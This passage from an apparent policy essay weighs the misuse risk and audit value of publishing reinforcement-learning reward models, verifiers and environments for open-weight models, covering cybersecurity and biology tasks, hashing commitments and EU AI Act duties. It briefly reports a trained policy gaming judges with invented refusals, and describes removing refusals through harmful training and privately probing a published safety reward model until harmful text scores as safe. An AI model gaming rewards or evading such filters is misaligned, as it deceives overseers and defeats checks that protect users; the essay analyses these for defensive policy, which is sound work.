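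Moonshot's standard uses closed models as the baseline. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and states that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Providers of closed models can monitor users and block accounts, so this baseline is too lenient if those safeguards work. Tse and colleagues therefore argue for stricter capability limits on open models, but Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get around their safeguards too.

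For environments, the result has two limits. Moonshot removed the text and the tasks together, so nobody can tell how much of the 9.5-point difference came from the tasks. The model had also been trained in hundreds of other domains, and a weaker model with less general training might depend more on specialised tasks, as Xiaomi's 9B model perhaps did.

Published cybersecurity environments could also undo some of this work, because they closely resemble the tasks that Moonshot removed. Undoing all of it would add about 9.5 points on this test and would require reinforcement learning on a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences, but the studies they cite filtered the pre-training data. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing Kimi K3 and filtered only later stages, so the effects of its filtering may be easier to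 reverse.

### How the risk differs by domain

| Domain | How well a program can score attempts | What is already public | How the skill could lead to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very well, when a problem has a known final answer | Large problem sets with answer checkers | Hardly at all |
| General coding | Fairly well, using tests | Hundreds of thousands of tasks | Indirectly, by improving hacking |
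| Cybersecurity | Well for single steps, less well for whole attacks | Bug records, hacking puzzles and MiMo's tasks | Directly, although defenders need the same skill |
| Biology | Well for exam-style questions, but real experiments need a laboratory | General science tasks, some in biology | Potentially very severe, but with practical obstacles |

Mathematics environments are the easiest to justify publishing. Good ones are plentiful, and a better maths model gives an attacker very little.

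The Kimi result suggests that general training contributes more to hacking ability than security tasks do, and coding is the part most likely to be responsible. But releasing one more coding environment adds little risk, because anyone who wants to train on coding tasks already has far more than they can use. Although cybersecurity tasks contribute less to hacking ability overall, releasing a set of them could add more risk if the set has few good substitutes.

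In biology, the worst outcomes are severe enough to justify caution even when they are unlikely. OpenAI tested for worst-case risks before it published its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at biological threat tasks, with access to web browsing. They did the same for cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a checkable answer.

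The resulting models were less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both domains. gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability beyond that of other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

The test by Wallace and colleagues is useful evidence that good environments can't make up for a weak base model, because OpenAI had far better training resources than most attackers would. But it dates from August 2025, and open models have since become much stronger. They also designed the test to measure the risk of releasing weights, so it doesn't separate what the tasks contributed from what the model could already do.

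An environment that scores biology questions also can't teach everything that a biological attack would require. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information, and suggest that information may not be the main barrier. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they offer limited reassurance. Tasks written specifically around biological threats would need to be judged separately from ordinary science questions, because few are public and they have fewer legitimate uses.

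### Whether weights or tasks are the bottleneck

Someone who thinks that publishing environments adds little risk can argue as follows:

1. A harmful model needs a capable starting point, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from tasks that the model never solves.
2. Capable open models already exist, and better ones appear every few months.
3. Training the largest ones takes computing power and expertise that few people have.
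4. People who have both can build their own tasks.
5. The release therefore adds little, because those who can use it don't need it.

The first two premises are well supported. Someone who waited three months for Moonshot's next free model gained 47.7 points on its exploit test. Most attackers seem to have little reason to train a model when waiting is so effective.

The third premise holds for models with a trillion parameters, which cost Xiaomi millions of dollars to train with reinforcement learning, but it is much weaker for a 9B model. Alibaba's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) gives the fourth premise some support, since it describes a cybersecurity model trained with the company's own data and reinforcement learning pipeline. But Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies. A team of five engineers might be able to rent enough computing power to train a mid-sized model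 and still lack the time to build and check 1,000 tasks. The release could save such a team a great deal of work.

The opposite argument also begins with public weights:

1. Weights and training algorithms are public, so they no longer hold an attacker back.
2. Realistic tasks with reliable scoring are still scarce.
3. Training on them makes a model better at harmful work.
4. Other people can reuse published tasks with little extra effort.
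5. The release therefore removes the main obstacle that remains.

The first premise is incomplete because it leaves out computing power. Auditors have found faults in well-funded developers' environments, which supports the second. The third is true of Xiaomi's 9B model, but the Kimi result suggests that a large model can acquire most of the skill without specialised tasks. *Avalon-M1* supports the fourth, since its developers trained on MiMo's environments soon after the release.

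Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to training a model. A criminal still needs a way into the target's network, and someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and laboratory skill.

The first argument is more convincing for refusal removal and for mathematics and general coding environments. The second is stronger for cybersecurity and for biology tasks written around specific threats, particularly when professional teams are working with small or mid-sized models. The main disagreement is about how long it would take to build a substitute. A release adds very little if a team could assemble a nearly equivalent set from public records in a few weeks, but a lot if that would take a year.

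### Defensive uses

The same components also help people trying to prevent harm, and an estimate of marginal risk should count that benefit. Some are purely defensive. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym, for example, list environments for detecting jailbreaks, resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document, and avoiding needless refusals.

Other components help researchers study attacks so that they can stop them. Feng and colleagues had to carry out harmful reinforcement learning to test their defence, which they did on three models with four algorithms. Shared reward models and tasks let other researchers compare defences under the same conditions. Developers without OpenAI's resources could also use published environments to run worst-case tests like those of Wallace and colleagues before releasing their weights.

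Vulnerability tasks can also help defenders, because finding a bug is the first step in fixing it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders often have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and that language models have already extended the reach of automated bug-finding tools. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Kapoor and colleagues also assume that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools, which is less certain when a strong model is free to everyone. A large company may benefit from the release immediately, while a small one with no security staff may only face better-equipped attackers.

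None of the defensive uses requires releasing every component publicly. For example, researchers studying resistant models could use a harmful-task environment under an access agreement. A fair comparison therefore counts only the defensive benefits that a more limited release would not provide.

### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to measure how much a released reward model, verifier or environment adds to what an attacker could already do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open weights themselves as unclear, and researchers have studied those far more. The available results each answer a different question:

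| Evidence | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's 9B model | Before and after training on the released tasks | What other public tasks would have taught |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | With and without security text and tasks | The separate effect of the tasks |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | A maximally trained model and existing models | The contribution of the environments |
| *Token Buncher* | Harmful reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning | The value of a ready-made reward model |

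A laboratory with secure facilities could measure the marginal effect of a cybersecurity environment fairly directly. It would train copies of one open model with equal computing power, some on the best tasks already public and some on those plus the new set, and compare them on different kinds of hacking tasks. Suppose the starting model solves 20% of the test tasks, the copies trained on only the older tasks solve 35%, and the copies trained on both sets solve 38%. Training on both sets raised the success rate by 18 points, but the release added only 3 of them.

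The laboratory would need several runs of each kind, because a 3-point difference could easily come from random seeds. It would also have to record how long a competent team needs to make the older tasks usable. If that takes six months, the release saves an attacker six months of work, which the 3-point difference doesn't reflect.

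## Deciding what to publish and in what form

A developer usually has to decide what to publish before anyone has measured the marginal risk, but it can decide separately for each component. It might publish a verifier's code, keep some tasks private and show preference data only to auditors. The formula and weights that combine the scores are the easiest to decide about, because auditors need them and they are of little use to a misuser who doesn't have the scorers. For the other components, the developer has to choose between several forms of release.

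| Form of release | What an auditor can establish | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anything the files can show, and other people can repeat the tests | A working component immediately |
| Delayed release | The same, but only after people have used the model for months | The same component later, when free substitutes may exist |
| Gated download | The same, if the developer approves the auditor's application | Nothing at first, but everything if an applicant lies or leaks a copy |
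| Access for named auditors | The same, but the public has to trust a few people's reports | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks the files |
| Description with a hash | What the developer says it rewarded and, if it later discloses the file, whether the file has changed | Ideas for building a substitute |
| Withholding | Only what the model's behaviour suggests | Nothing new |

A developer can widen access later but can't take back files that people have copied. If the risk is uncertain and potentially serious, the developer should therefore start with a narrower release and set a date to review that decision.

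Restricting access also makes flaws harder for outsiders to find. Vals AI could find the leaked answers in MiMo's coding tasks because Xiaomi had published the tasks. Someone with only Xiaomi's description of its defences would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

Delaying publication reduces risk only if something changes in the meantime. After a jump like the one from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, tasks that would have improved the older model might add little to the newer one. The developer should therefore delay until a condition is met, such as a freely available model reaching a certain score without training on the tasks.

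In a gated download, people identify themselves and accept terms before they get the files. This deters casual misuse, but any approved person could leak them. If each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87% with 200 approved people and 5% with five named auditors. The developer can reduce the risk further by having the auditors work on the developer's machines.

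### Committing to a file without publishing it

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unpredictable file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash.

Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a judge's rubric on the day it releases a model. A year later, an auditor receives the rubric under a confidentiality agreement and computes its hash. If the two hashes match, the rubric hasn't changed since the release. To check that the training run used this rubric, the auditor would still need logged rollouts.

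Publishing the hash of a very short file can reveal its contents. If the file holds only two reward weights, each between 0 and 1 with one decimal place, there are 121 possibilities, and anyone can hash them all to find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and giving the string only to auditors.

The developer can hash each task in a set separately and combine the results into a single published hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree. An auditor then picks 30 tasks at random, and the developer discloses only those, with the extra hashes needed to prove that they belong to the original set. If a tenth of the tasks are broken, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one broken task.

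### Costs other than misuse

Published tasks become less useful as tests once other developers train on them. Li and colleagues set aside 100 TMax tasks for testing and trained on others from the same public collection. Their four final models solved between 34 and 44 of the 100. Avalon-M1 was also trained on TMax, so its score on those 100 tasks would mean little unless its developers had excluded them from training. A model that had memorised 20 of the tasks and could solve 40% of the rest would solve 52 of the 100. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping some tasks private and publishing their hash.

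A published reward model is easier to game, because anyone can use it to score drafts in private. If a website ranks users' answers with a public reward model, someone could generate 100 answers and post only the one that scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, that answer will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, even if readers find it no better than the others. In a more extreme case, Liu and colleagues' policy learned to impress judges with invented refusals.

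Preference data can expose the people who wrote the prompts. Removing usernames isn't enough to prevent this. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one user from her searches within days. Conversations with a chatbot often contain more personal detail than search queries.

Licences can also prevent publication, which is why NVIDIA promised to release only the data it had the right to redistribute. A developer who wanted to publish text written by a commercial model would first have to check whether the provider's terms restrict its use in training other models. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, for example, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write a scoring rubric for each prompt.

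Environments are also worth money. Vendors sell them to laboratories, but Avalon-M1's developers got MiMo's for free. Building the tasks can cost more than training on them. In the talk *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026), Prime Intellect's applied research lead, estimates that 1,000 training steps on the large open model GLM-5 cost about $50,000 in rented computing power. Paying two engineers to build tasks for six months could easily cost more. Brown recommends that companies train on tasks representative of their own work, but publishing such tasks may also reveal confidential code or procedures.

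Running a downloaded environment is a security risk because it means running a stranger's code. The environments Brown describes are Python packages that can install other packages and fetch data, and users can run them directly on a laptop. There seems to be no published case of a malicious training environment, but attackers regularly upload malicious packages to Python's public registry.

The policy can also do damage. Li and colleagues ran their agent on TMax tasks with full administrator rights and no approval prompts. For safety, they relied on isolated virtual machines and limits on time and turns. Anyone who runs a downloaded environment should isolate it the same way and keep passwords and access keys off the machine. The publisher can help by listing the exact version and hash of every package the environment installs.

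### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models that developers make available in the EU, including as downloads. According to the National Law Review, the amendments of July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but not the rules for these models.

Developers of these models normally have to keep a technical file for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes an exemption from both duties for open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Exempt developers must still have a copyright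 policy and publish a summary of the training content.

None of this requires a developer to publish a reward model, verifier or environment. The closest provision is in *Annex XI*, which lists "what the model is designed to optimise for" among the contents of the technical file. Exempt developers don't have to write the file, and other developers give it to the EU's AI Office only on request. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must also specify how they intend any model with systemic risk to operate, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. That specification wouldn't reveal the rewards, but an auditor who obtained both could compare them.

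The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention reward models only to let developers exclude the computation used to train them from a model's total. The guidelines imply that a developer can restrict its reward components without losing the exemption for the model. The conditions concern the model's own licence and published information, so a research-only licence on an environment shouldn't disqualify the model, although the same licence on the model itself would.

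A reward model could itself count as a general-purpose model. The guidelines' main test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. A reward model that outputs only a number would fail the second part, but a generative reward model might pass both.

A developer that builds a generative reward model on another company's model normally takes on the duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the developer fine-tunes it on 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers, the fine-tuning uses 200 million tokens, or about 1/75,000 as many.

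The Act regulates other open-source components even more lightly. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says that people who publish them under a free licence shouldn't have to meet the Act's requirements toward companies that use them. The recital encourages but doesn't oblige these publishers to write model cards and data sheets.

The training-content summary comes closest to describing the rewards because it covers every stage of training, including alignment. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section where developers name any publicly available general-purpose model that supplied AI feedback for reinforcement learning, and another where they give a narrative description of data that people labelled for them. An auditor might learn which model acted as judge and that people compared answers, but not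 what the rubric rewarded. The template has no field for reward models, verifiers, environments or reward weights.

Developers can also describe a task set in general terms without naming it, because they have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. If each of MiMo's 7,000 released tasks contained 10,000 tokens, the whole set would contain 70 million.

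The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish the summary. But a complete summary can leave nearly every question about the rewards unanswered, so the developer still decides whether to publish the components themselves.

### Deciding about a mathematics verifier

Suppose a developer has written an answer matcher, trained a model on 40,000 maths problems and kept another 2,000 for testing. A textbook publisher licensed 3,000 of the training problems to the developer but doesn't allow redistribution.

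The developer should publish the matcher and the other 37,000 training problems with their answers. This would let an auditor measure the matcher's errors and see most of what the model was trained on. It would give almost no help to someone seeking to misuse the release, because good maths tasks are already plentiful. For the licensed problems, the developer can publish the book titles, problem numbers and hashes, so that an auditor who owns the books can rebuild the set. The developer should keep the 2,000 test problems private and publish their hash.

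If the publisher's licence covered most of the problems, the developer would instead publish the matcher in full but show the licensed problems only to named auditors, provided the licence allowed that.

### Deciding about a harmlessness reward model

The second developer has trained a safety reward model on 100,000 preference pairs. Contractors wrote 70,000 of the prompts, and the other 30,000 came from users' conversations. In 2,000 of the contractors' pairs, the rejected answer contains dangerous instructions that would work.

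This developer should publish the reward model's weights so that auditors can search for needless refusals and prejudice against particular groups. Someone who wanted to misuse the weights would gain little, because there are already easier ways to remove a model's refusals.

The developer should be more cautious with the preference pairs. If 4% of the users' conversations contain details that could identify someone, that is 1,200 conversations, and a filter that caught 95% of them would still miss 60. The developer should therefore publish only the 68,000 safe pairs from contractors. If its privacy terms allow, it can let named auditors read the users' pairs on its own machines. It can withhold the 2,000 dangerous pairs and publish their hash.

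The developer should also train a second reward model on the public pairs alone and report how often the two models choose the same answer in new pairs. If they agree on 97% of pairs, the public data is a good guide to what the released model learned. If they agree on only 80%, the missing pairs matter, and auditors should concentrate on those.

The decision to publish the weights would change if the developer also used this reward model to block harmful answers in its own service. Anyone could privately test different wordings of a harmful answer until the model scored one as safe, and the developer would have no record of the attempts and no way to close the person's account in response. The developer should either train a separate model for the service or keep the weights private and let auditors submit text for scoring. Auditors could still test 1,000 matched pairs with 2,000 submissions,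 but they couldn't run a gradient-based search or examine the model's activations.

### Deciding about exploit-writing tasks

The third developer has 800 tasks, each built around a program with a known flaw that the program's maker has since fixed. The policy earns the reward if it writes code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. These tasks go further than MiMo's published cybersecurity tasks, in which the policy only has to cause the right crash.

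This developer should publish a description of the tasks, a hash of the whole set and the verifier's measured error rates, and give the tasks themselves to a few named auditors. The auditors can check whether the tasks work and whether the verifier rewards anything unintended. A misuser would learn how the developer designed the tasks but would still have to build and test their own. Withholding the tasks would also hinder defenders, so the named group should include researchers who want to use them to find and fix flaws. The developer should review the decision every six months.

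The most important consideration is how long a competent team would need to build a substitute. The developer could test this by paying two outside engineers to spend three weeks building a similar set of tasks from public bug records. It could then train separate copies of the same open model on the two sets. If the engineers' tasks produced most of the improvement that the originals did, keeping the originals private would do little to stop attackers, and the developer should publish them, perhaps through a gated download at first. If the engineers had only a few working tasks after three weeks, the developer should keep the restrictions.

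### The minimum publication record

Whatever form of release a developer chooses, it should publish a short record with each component. For the maths verifier, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, with a hash of every file |
| Training stage | Second reinforcement learning stage, steps 1 to 1,200 |
| Reward weights | Correctness 1.0 throughout; format 0.1, falling steadily to 0 by step 600 |
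| Known defects | Rejects 9% of correct answers, mostly those with units, based on 400 labelled outputs |
| Differences from production | Leaves out 3,000 licensed problems |
| Reports and corrections | Public issue page, reply within 14 days, a new version number for every correction |

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice already covers some of this, including a hash of the model, a list of other published assets with their licences, and a description of what training optimised for. Most of the form goes to the authorities only on request, but a developer that has filled it in could publish these three items and add the information the form doesn't cover.

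The record should show how the reward weights changed during training, because a single value can be misleading. Weng and colleagues combined a rubric score, a score from automatic checks and a judge's overall score:

reward = (rubric + checks + α × overall) / (2 + α)

They steadily lowered α, the weight of the overall score, during training. Suppose answer A has rubric and check scores that add up to 1.8 and an overall score of 0.5, while answer B has 1.6 and 0.9. With α = 1, B scores higher, at 0.83 to A's 0.77. With α = 0, A scores higher, at 0.90 to B's 0.80. An auditor who knew only the starting value of α would be wrong about which answer scored higher by the end of training.

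A record of defects is most useful when it lists them task by task. Li and colleagues gave a reason code for each TMax task they found invalid. Most of these had failed their own check of the starting state. Anyone with such a list can skip the broken tasks without repeating the tests.

The entry on differences from production should cover how the published files differ from those used in training and how the training set-up differs from the product. Li and colleagues used the same agent program for training and deployment, but turned off its memory, automatic summaries and request retries during training. A fault that appears only when the deployed agent summarises a long conversation might not have occurred in training, so people running the published environment wouldn't see it.

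Corrections also have to reach people who downloaded an earlier version, as Cursor's outdated copies of SWE-bench's containers showed. A developer can reach more of these people by offering a mailing list and having the software warn users when their version has a known fault. The developer should normally keep old versions available, because auditors need them to study the models they were used to train. But if a version exposes personal data or dangerous instructions, the developer should remove it from public download, keep its hash in the record and explain the removal.
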